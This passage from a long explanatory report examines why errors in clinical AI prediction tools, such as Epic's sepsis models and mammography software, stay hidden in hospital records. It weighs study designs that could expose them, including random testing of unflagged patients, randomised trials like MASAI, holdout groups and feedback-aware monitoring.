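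The last row probably understates what the model could do, because Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and an early cut-off leaves fewer scores and fewer test results. Epic raised another objection, telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had reported better patient outcomes with the model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). A mediocre model could have that effect if its alerts made staff pay more attention to sepsis, and outcomes at a few hospitals would not show which patients it missed. The model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

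#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the alerts were correct. The study left out the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis patients who met the definition within an hour, before a blood count was available or the model could give a reliable score.

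All four health systems were already using the new version's alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have prompted physicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which form part of the sepsis definition, and so may have inflated the measured accuracy. They are somewhat reassured that sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived than before. This is weak evidence, because the old version had also been sending alerts. The sepsis rate could also have stayed the same if high scores led physicians to treat more patients while low scores led them to overlook others. Testing both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

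Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did test the new version silently, storing its scores for 198,494 visits without showing them to clinicians (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). With the same basic definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89, within the range that Wong's team found with the alerts on. The alerts may have inflated that team's results only a little, although the hospitals and their patients differed.

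Two other definitions gave AUCs of 0.85 and 0.94. The number of patients classified as having sepsis varied even more, from 2,366 to 5,832, so the choice of definition affected which outputs counted as errors.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test on which the first version had done badly. When they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, the AUC under the main definition did not fall. But that definition dates sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic, so the restriction removed very little. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.75. The new version still seems to have some predictive value before physicians act, while the old one had barely any.

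Even the silent test could not find patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because the main definition still requires cultures and antibiotics.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told Wong's team that more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the second version came out.

### Who looked, and what they needed

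| System | Time from introduction to published finding | Who found the fault | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography software | 9 years | Academic researchers with federal funding | Cancers within a year of screening; facilities without the software | A larger study agreed in 2015; Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying |
| Cost-based risk score | At least 4 years | Academic researchers with one hospital's records | Chronic illnesses and test results | The manufacturer worked on a new label |
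| Cancer mortality model | About 3 years | Researchers at the university that used it | Deaths | The researchers advised closer attention to performance and retraining |
| Veterans' risk score | 6½ years | Researchers inside and outside the Veterans Health Administration (Kolla and colleagues) | Deaths and hospital admissions | The researchers called for regular monitoring |
| Epic's first sepsis model | 3 years | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Another definition of sepsis; the timing of physicians' orders | Epic released a new version, but many hospitals kept the old one |

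These times include the years researchers needed to collect outcomes and publish. In the two pandemic cases, the decline began only after the hospitals had introduced the scores. Even so, physicians used each of the other three systems for years while an existing fault remained unpublished.

In the published accounts, no error was discovered through an accident report or a regulator's inspection. Someone with access to thousands of patients' records had to decide to run a comparison, which neither a patient nor a physician who noticed one odd score could have done. Several of these researchers worked at the hospitals that used the systems, so they were outsiders only to the manufacturer. That independence mattered more than independence from the hospital, because it allowed them to use a different label from the manufacturer's.

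### Adverse-event reports and recalls

The main public sources for FDA-authorised devices are the agency's database of adverse events and its list of recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for reports about all 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 and searched safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either search for 826 of the devices (91 per cent). Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

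Such low figures could mean that most AI devices work well, or that few people notice when one doesn't. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report in either source. Either the search by device name missed some reports, or the manufacturers learned of many faults in another way. Either way, the absence of a report is weak evidence that a device is safe.

Recalls were also far less common for standalone software (14 of 664 devices) than for devices that combine software with equipment (29 of 239). Equipment has more parts that can fail, and its failures are easier to see. A nurse notices when a machine overheats, but the physician who sent the woman with the embolism home would have had nothing to report. Only 26 of the 903 devices had a report or notice about their output, the category where one would expect a wrong diagnosis to appear.

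Even the reports that people file can't show how often errors happen. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16 per cent of which described actual harm. That figure is not a rate of harm, because no one knows how many patients the devices had assessed or how many harmful errors went unreported. The review found no estimate of AI-related harm based on the number of patients exposed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) questions whether a reporting system built for medical devices in general can capture the faults peculiar to AI.

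The count of recalls does not include many hospital models, because hospitals have generally adopted prediction tools such as Epic's as part of their record software, without FDA authorisation.

### Checks by hospitals

Hospitals could fill some of this gap by testing models on their own patients. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 65 per cent of hospitals in a national survey for 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent said they had checked for bias. The American government's health-technology office reported higher figures for 2024, when about four in five hospitals with such models said they had evaluated accuracy.

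Hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" can mean anything from a spreadsheet to a study like Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* shows why such tests are needed. It found that Epic's models had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in Epic's own reports.

But a local check cannot be more accurate than the local labels it uses. The screening hospital that knew of only 20 of its 200 missed patients could still have truthfully reported in a survey that it had evaluated its model. Ansari, Baur and Admon add that treatment in response to a prediction can also distort the labels (*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, 2026). A survey that asked only whether hospitals check their models would miss these problems. Asking which patients had a confirmed outcome would be more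 useful.

### What the documentation leaves out

An observer needs to know what a model was meant to predict and how its developers tested it before testing it independently. Public documents for AI devices often give little of this detail. Ren's team found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices, or 56 per cent. Another 218 had no such study, and the information was missing for the remaining 180. Only 91 devices had a reported study from the development stage.

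Of the devices with a clinical study, 2.6 per cent were recalled, compared with 7.8 per cent of those without one. Testing may catch faults early, or careful manufacturers may be more likely both to run studies and to catch faults early. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues still estimated a higher risk of recall for devices missing clinical study information, but the uncertainty range also included a lower risk.

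Epic gives the full details of its sepsis model to its customers but not to the public, according to Dutta's team. A federal rule required makers of certified record systems to give hospitals more information about predictive models from January 2025, though the health department later proposed to drop that requirement. Such details matter because a hospital that had known how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset could have predicted that the advertised AUC overstated how well the model would perform for the hospital's purposes.

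An observer judging whether errors might be hidden would also need to know whether physicians were already using the model, or an earlier version of it, when they produced the training and test data. A document can report a large test set and a high AUC without mentioning this. A published evaluation may also describe a version that hospitals no longer use. *From model failure to system harm* cites a finding that 44.9 per cent of FDA-authorised AI devices in radiology had received software updates.

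### What known failures say about unknown ones

Researchers could publish these five cases only because they had evidence of the faults, so the cases may not be representative of what goes wrong. If they examined 100 systems and found faults in five, the list of five would look the same whether the other 95 were sound or had faults they lacked the data to detect.

One can take the cases as encouraging. The systems were widely used, and although some were proprietary, outside researchers used ordinary hospital records to find the errors. Epic and the maker of the cost score then worked on better versions. The researchers also disagreed in public and repeated one another's work. It took years, but people could tell that these systems were wrong, which Froomkin and colleagues worried would be impossible with a dominant system.

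The evidence these studies used gives less reason for confidence. Fenton's team used cancers that appeared after the mammogram and data from facilities without the software, Obermeyer's used illnesses that the cost score was not designed to predict, and Parikh's used deaths. In each case, the model had little or no influence on the decisive evidence. The Epic studies had the weakest evidence of this kind and also leave the largest group of patients unexamined, those whose sepsis nobody recognised.

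The faults researchers found were too many false alarms, a poor AUC, a biased label and a loss of accuracy over time, all of which appear in averages across many patients. None of the five cases is the kind of error Froomkin and colleagues described, in which a system consistently misdiagnoses one kind of patient, physicians follow it, and no contrary result is left. These methods would probably miss such errors even if they were common, so their absence from the list doesn't show whether they are rare or just undetected.

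The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024 and has now authorised about 1,450. Roughly a third have been on the market for at most a little over two years, which is less time than researchers took to publish any of the five findings. More faults will probably be found in these newer devices, even if they are no worse than the older ones.

Two teams could estimate how many faults remain undetected in a group of models by each searching the group and comparing what they find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team found 20 faults, the other found 15 and 10 were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams would have found 25 faults, leaving an estimated five undetected.

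The estimate assumes that each team had a chance of finding every fault. If both teams used hospital records, neither could find a fault whose evidence had never reached those records. Even if there were 50 such faults, the teams would still report the same 25 and estimate that five remained.

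## Study designs that produce the missing data, and what they cost

Finding errors that do not show up in the records requires observations that ordinary care does not produce. Depending on how an error stays hidden, a hospital may need to test patients who seemed well, collect diagnoses made without the model, or follow patients whose physicians never saw its output.

### Testing patients whom the model did not flag

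A hospital can look for missed disease by testing a random sample of the patients its model did not flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 500 were ill and the model flagged 300 of them. The other 200 were among the 9,400 patients it did not flag. Only 20 of those 200 came back, so the recorded sensitivity was 94 per cent instead of 60.

Suppose the hospital now picks 500 of the 9,400 at random and tests them. It should find about 11 cases, or 2.2 per cent. That implies about 207 missed cases among all 9,400 and a sensitivity of 300/507, or 59 per cent. With only 11 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.2 per cent runs from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent. The model could therefore have missed from 104 to 367 patients, and its sensitivity could be from 45 to 74 per cent. This range is wide, but it excludes the recorded 94 per cent. If the records had been right, the 500 tests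 would have found about one case.

When the disease is rarer, a study needs many more patients to reach the same precision. In each row below, the model flags 6 per cent of patients and its true sensitivity is 60 per cent.

| Ill patients per 10,000 | Unflagged patients tested | Missed cases the hospital should find | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 11 | 45–74% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 43 | 53–67% |
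| 50 | 500 | 1 | 22–98% |
| 50, with ten hospitals pooling their results | 5,000 | 11 | 45–74% |

The precision depends mainly on how many missed cases the hospital finds, not on how many tests it does. Finding one missed case takes 47 tests for the more common disease and 470 for the rarer one. At an assumed $200 a test, that costs $9,400 and $94,000 respectively. With 500 tests for the rarer disease, the hospital also has about a one in three chance of finding no missed cases, which it might take as a sign that few are being missed.

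*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) identifies this shortage of confirmed diagnoses as the main obstacle to monitoring. Hospitals often have cheaper information about the same patients, such as a second model's output. Prediction-powered methods use this information for every patient and correct it with confirmed diagnoses from a few. These methods save few tests if the second model makes the same mistakes as the first.

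A hospital could also save tests by testing patients just below the model's threshold more often than other unflagged patients, because it would expect most of the missed cases there. Every unflagged patient still needs some chance of a test, since a patient whose disease the model consistently fails to recognise may have a very low score. The hospital then has to allow for the unequal chances when it calculates the total.

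A random sample can also give the first hint of a consistent error. Suppose 300 of the 9,400 unflagged patients have heart failure, and 60 of those 300 are among the 200 patients whose disease the model missed. A random sample of 500 unflagged patients should then include about 16 with heart failure, 3 of whom have the disease, and 484 without heart failure, 7 or 8 of whom have it. Three cases are too few to establish a consistent error, but they give the hospital a reason to test another 100 unflagged patients with heart failure, about 20 of whom should have the disease.

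The people who read the tests should not know the model's output. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for checks on language models that grade clinical text, and their reasoning also applies to diagnostic AI. They also advise against reviewing only cases where the model and a clinician disagree, because when they agree, both may have made the same error. A random sample should therefore include cases where they agreed.

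Such tests show whether a disease is present, but not what would have happened under a different treatment, so they would not help with the coma patients or the radiotherapy centre. The test also has to be safe enough to give to people who are probably well. A blood test usually is, but it would be hard to justify inserting an instrument into the coronary arteries of 500 low-risk patients.

### Opinions formed without the model

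A cheaper method is to have physicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's output. Suppose their first opinions identify 225 of the 300 ill patients whom the model flagged and 90 of the 200 it missed. If the hospital tests everyone whom either the physician or the model suspects, it finds those 90 missed cases, and the recorded sensitivity falls to 300/390, or 77 per cent. That is closer to the true figure of 60 per cent, but the 110 ill patients whom both overlooked are still missing from the data.

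Capture-recapture, the method used to count fish in a lake, accounts for only some of the ill patients that both the model and the physicians missed. The model found 300 ill patients and the physicians found 315, including 225 that both found, so the estimated total is 300 × 315 / 225, or 420. The true total is 500. The estimate is too low because disease that is hard for the model to recognise is often hard for physicians to recognise too.

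Writing down a first opinion takes time with every patient, and the hospital has to pay for tests that the physician might have dropped after seeing a low score. The opinions may also become less independent of the model over the years. The psychology students repeated an AI's errors after they stopped using it, which suggests that a physician's first opinion could eventually contain the model's mistakes.

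A second model could take the physician's place. Froomkin and colleagues compare this to hurricane forecasting, where meteorologists get their best forecasts by combining several models. They would give every model the same full database but require a meaningful difference in programming or training. They think this may be better than a control group or separate databases, but somewhat unlikely to happen. Models are expensive to develop but cheap to use on each additional patient, so a single firm may dominate. Firms also guard their data, and the law might have to force them to license it to competitors.

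Even then, rival models might make the same mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a support system for paediatricians in which language models graded the system's answers. The models' grades agreed with one another more than with physicians' grades, and a panel of several models matched the physicians no better than the best single model did. Diagnostic models may behave differently, but a hospital shouldn't assume that two products from different firms make independent errors. The hospital could check by giving the second model the cases that its own random tests had found.

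Hospitals can also run a model silently, without showing physicians its scores, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. But this adds no tests, so if physicians decide not to test a patient, the hospital still doesn't know whether a low score was right. Hospitals also can't learn from a silent run how physicians will respond once they see the scores.

### Following patients after they leave

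Some missed diseases are recorded later, at another hospital or in a death register. Suppose the hospital links its stored outputs to such records and finds 60 of the missed patients in addition to the 20 who returned. The recorded sensitivity falls from 300/320 (94 per cent) to 300/380 (79 per cent). The other 120 missed patients have recovered, or nobody has diagnosed them yet.

Linking records costs little per patient and requires no extra tests. The hospital must have kept every output, including the low scores, and have permission to combine the records. The main drawback is that the evidence usually arrives after patients have already been harmed.

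### Assigning the model at random

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns some hospitals or wards to use the model and others to work without it. Researchers then compare the outcomes of all patients in the two groups. This comparison can expose a harmful policy even when the AUC rises, as it did at the radiotherapy centre. Assigning whole hospitals rather than individual patients makes physicians less likely to apply what they have learned from the model to patients in the comparison group.

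Such trials need many patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50 to 40 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 patients in each group if they assigned patients individually. They might need twice as many if they assigned whole centres, because patients at the same centre tend to have similar outcomes. To detect a rise in deaths from 4 to 6 per 1,000, they would need about 19,500 patients in each group, even if they assigned patients individually.

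Researchers have nevertheless completed several trials of this general kind. *Just Trial Once* cites PROTEUS, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis of heart disease from ultrasound scans, as a failure, and the INSPIRE trials of antibiotic advice as more positive. In some trials, every hospital or practice eventually gets the model, but they start in stages, in random order. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such trial in Welsh primary care, of a model that predicts emergency admissions.

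Running the model silently in the comparison hospitals would make a trial more informative about hidden errors. Suppose each group of hospitals sees 10,000 patients like those in the example. In the comparison group, physicians test some patients on their own judgement and find 80 of the 200 whom the silent model would have missed. In the group that uses the model, the low scores reassure physicians, and they find only 20. The difference of 60 estimates how many diagnoses the model caused physicians to miss.

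*Just Trial Once* contains a formal version of this comparison. Its method for estimating a new model's effect can rely on the assumption that physicians who receive no alert act as they would without a model. Researchers can test that assumption by comparing patients without an alert in one group with similar patients in the other. The British mammogram readers found fewer cancers when the AI had missed them, which suggests that the assumption will sometimes fail. The comparison would still not reveal the 120 ill patients whom physicians overlook with or without the model.

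### The MASAI trial

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI shows what it takes to obtain such evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. They later excluded 19 of the women.

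The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial AI product (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans (The ASCO Post). It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial did not test AI working alone.

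The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which physicians diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further screening is planned. These can include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Because the researchers assigned the women to groups at random, any systematic difference between the groups should come from the method of screening.

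| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 per cent or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly met the standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. AusDoc's headline and ecancer nevertheless presented the 12 per cent difference as a reduction.

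The higher sensitivity is better supported, but it doesn't mean that radiologists using AI missed far fewer dangerous cancers. The reported rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93). Some of the other additional cancers found with AI might have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI increased detected cancers by 29 per cent and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

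The trial tested one version of one product, took nearly five years from the first participant to the final results, and needed more than 100,000 women to produce about 175 interval cancers. The average could still hide a consistent error. If the AI caused readers to miss five tumours of a rare type instead of two, the three extra cases would hardly affect the total. But the researchers have a list of the women who developed interval cancers, so they can go back to those mammograms and look for a common feature. Hospitals that do not follow patients after a normal result have no such list.

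### What the trial says about the next version

Suppose the manufacturer releases a new version of the AI that lowers the scores of 500 women from 10 to 9. In the trial, two radiologists read these women's mammograms and found 20 cancers. With the new version, only one radiologist would read them, and the lower score might make that reader less suspicious. Nobody in the trial read such mammograms under those conditions, so the reader might find all 20 cancers or miss all 20. If the reader missed all 20 and they appeared before the next screening, the number of interval cancers would rise from 82 to 102, more than in the group without AI.

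*Just Trial Once* describes which changes to a model an earlier trial can cover. Suppose a hospital tested a model that sends an alert when the predicted risk is above 50 per cent. If the hospital raises the threshold to 60 per cent, it can use the comparison group to see what happens to patients between 50 and 60 per cent without an alert. If it lowers the threshold to 40 per cent, it has no data on patients between 40 and 50 per cent who triggered an alert, because neither group included any. The trial can then give only a range of possible results, which widens as the new version's outputs differ from the old one's for more patients.

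The paper therefore recommends testing several models in the same trial. If one of them had sent alerts above 40 per cent, the researchers would have had the missing outcomes. They could also have checked the method's assumption that patients who receive the same output do at least as well with the more accurate model. But each added model needs its own group of hospitals, which makes the trial larger or each comparison less precise.

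### A permanent comparison group

After a trial ends, a hospital that keeps retraining its model still needs outcomes that the model has not influenced. One solution is a holdout group of patients for whom physicians never receive the model's score. These patients can have the same treatments as others, and the developer retrains the model only on their records. If the radiotherapy centre had continued to treat everyone in such a group, 40 per cent of its patients with fast tumours would have survived six months, twice the share among patients with fast tumours who lost treatment.

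A small group gives the developer too little data to build a good model, while a large one leaves many patients without its help. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, express the total cost as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

Here *N* is the number of patients and *n* the number in the holdout group. The average cost is *k*₁ for a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. As *n* grows, *k*₂ falls by less with each added person, so at some point enlarging the holdout group raises the total cost.

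They apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Physicians would give aspirin to the 10 per cent of women with the highest scores, which lowers their risk by about 37 per cent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, the calculation covers 400,000 women. The best size for the holdout group, the women who get no score, is 10,271, or 2.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A different way of estimating the size gave 13,313 women but almost the same number of expected cases, 8,164 instead of 8,172, so the exact size matters little. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 more cases in the holdout group than if those women had had scores. They did not have the original patient data, so they simulated how the score improves with more records.

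Under these assumptions, the best size for the group without scores grows with the square root of the population. With four times as many women, the group would need to be only twice as large, so the share of women without a score would halve. This favours national programmes over single hospitals.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, if risks change over time and an accurate score helps patients, using a holdout group eventually beats both keeping the old model and retraining it on records it has influenced. The excess cost of those two methods grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, *N*, because more data do not remove their bias. With a holdout group and suitably frequent updates, the excess cost can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3). With eight times as many patients, the excess cost would be at least eight times as large under the biased methods, but could be only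 about four times as large with a holdout group.

The calculation concerns a model's average accuracy, so a holdout group of the best size may still be too small to reveal an error that affects one patient in a thousand. A holdout group also doesn't supply missing tests. If physicians overlook a disease without the model's help, the holdout group's records will list those patients as healthy too, and the hospital will still need to test a random sample. Physicians who use the model for other patients may also apply what they learn from it to the holdout group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest preventing this by having separate clinicians look after the two groups.

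### Monitoring when treatment prevents the outcome

A hospital without a holdout group may still have patients whom physicians did not treat after seeing the model's output. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) works out when a hospital can monitor a model using only these patients.

Suppose a model predicts a 40 per cent risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery for each of 100 patients. Anaesthetists give 60 of them a preventive drug, and the hospital monitors the other 40. If the anaesthetists' choice depended only on the model's prediction and other recorded facts, the hospital can compare similar patients and use the untreated ones to check whether the prediction is still right. If it is, about 16 of the 40 should have nausea and vomiting in the simplest case.

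If the anaesthetists also considered something unrecorded, such as how easily a patient gets seasick, the 40 may have a lower risk than the rest. Perhaps only 12 of them (30 per cent) vomit. The hospital can still detect a change if this difference of 10 percentage points stays constant. A later rise from 30 to 40 per cent among untreated patients would then mean a similar rise for everyone. But if anaesthetists come to trust the model more and change whom they treat, the difference may change too, and the hospital can no longer tell whether the model has deteriorated.

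Feng and colleagues monitor a model by adding up the differences between its predictions and the outcomes as patients arrive, and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. They tried the method on records from a group of hospitals, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was locked, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. They warn that too much trust in a model may delay an alarm, since physicians who treat nearly all high-risk patients leave few untreated patients to monitor.

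These alarms respond to change, so a model that has underestimated the risk of patients with heart failure since its release may not trigger one. The method also requires a recorded outcome, so it would not catch a blood clot for which nobody ordered a scan.

Hospitals also have to decide what to measure. Pirracchio and Xia (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulate six monitoring procedures, each combining one of three performance measures with one of two data sources. Some procedures performed better than others, so a hospital's report that it monitors its model tells readers little unless it also names the procedure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* adds that monitoring based on cause and effect works only if the data are enough to identify the model's effect. Hospital records may not be enough where physicians always follow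 the model.

### When withholding a model is acceptable

Froomkin and colleagues consider a control group "likely a non-starter" for anyone convinced that the model is better than physicians, because on that view patients in the group would get worse care. They also see no obvious way to decide how large the group should be or how long to keep it. The work on holdout groups offers a way to choose the size, but the ethical objection remains.

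Chislett and colleagues see the objection as a conflict between the interests of patients in the holdout group and those of everyone else. A physician should use an accurate score when one is available, but if every physician does, retraining may make the score worse for all later patients. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may work poorly for groups that seldom volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals at random would let each physician treat all patients alike, but care would differ between hospitals. Creating a holdout group without patients' consent could damage trust, however the group is chosen.

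They accept that a holdout group may be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because the danger is not immediate and family doctors have many other reasons to act. For Epic's sepsis model, they call a holdout group a gross violation of research ethics, because a missing alert could lead to a patient's death within hours.

That judgement assumes that the alerts help, but at the University of Michigan, the model's first version did slightly worse than chance at predicting sepsis before treatment began. Withholding such a model does not deprive patients of a known benefit, and its false alarms may do harm. Before a hospital introduces a model with no proven benefit, a randomised trial is therefore easier to defend than using the model for everyone. If the hospital can't install it on every ward at once, it can choose the order at random.

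Chislett and colleagues point out that once a trial shows a clear benefit, a holdout group lacks the uncertainty that usually justifies randomisation and serves only to keep the model accurate for others. For a fast and deadly disease, a hospital may have to accept a less accurate update or test random samples of unflagged patients instead of keeping a holdout group. These tests can also help the patients tested, since some will learn they have a disease that the model missed.

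For patients in a coma, researchers could randomly assign whether physicians see a new model's prediction. No one would have to continue treatment that a family wanted to stop. The trial would show whether more patients recover when physicians don't have the prediction. But physicians in both groups would still rely on older tests, so errors in those tests would remain hidden.

### Relying on physicians to disagree

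Froomkin and colleagues also consider splitting patients and their records between several models, which would periodically exchange what they had learned. They reject this because each model would have less data and its patients might get worse care. They find it attractive to tax diagnostic AI to pay for a small corps of radiologists who would check the models and label new images, but they see no good way to decide how large the corps should be.

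They look more favourably on changing malpractice law. One rule would protect a physician who overrules the model unless he was grossly negligent, but leave him liable if he fails to overrule it when he should have. They prefer a rule that makes the standard of care a model plus meaningful review by a physician. A physician who departed from the output would then have to defend the decision on its merits, like any other medical decision. They expect this to lead to fewer unjustified overrides than the first rule would. It would also be expensive, since hospitals would have to keep paying physicians, and some patients might not be able to afford the care.

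The rule produces useful data only when a physician overrules a wrong output and is right. Froomkin and colleagues admit that they cannot predict whether this would happen often enough. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for physicians to correct. The experiments also found that physicians often accept the errors that look most convincing.

In the 10,000-patient example, suppose physicians overrule the model and test 300 unflagged patients who worry them, and find 30 of the 200 missed cases. That is nearly three times as many as the hospital found with 500 random tests. But physicians chose these 300 patients because they looked ill, so the hospital can't use the result to estimate how many cases remain among the other 9,100 unflagged patients. Random tests help fewer patients directly but allow the hospital to estimate the total number of missed cases. A legal duty to review outputs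 would therefore be more useful if hospitals also tested some patients about whom the physician and the model agreed.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask about a model's accuracy and seldom about how a hospital obtained the outcomes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 review that found only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The figure is old, but they still describe monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They want manufacturers to use separate statistical tests for changes in the incoming data and for declining performance. Without a confirmed diagnosis, neither test would reveal a missed disease.

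The FDA's change plans for future updates can also rest on accuracy alone, as the one for Fibresolve did. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that the American approach could let errors caused by retraining go unnoticed. They contrast it with that of the European Union, which requires a new approval for each update. But a new approval would also miss these errors if the old model had influenced the test data.

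The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. That clause may not cover a locked model that a developer retrains separately, and the Act does not require a comparison group or tests of patients the system did not flag.

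Requiring hospitals to monitor accuracy would reveal more if they also had to report how many patients the AI did not flag had a confirmed diagnosis, and how they chose those patients.
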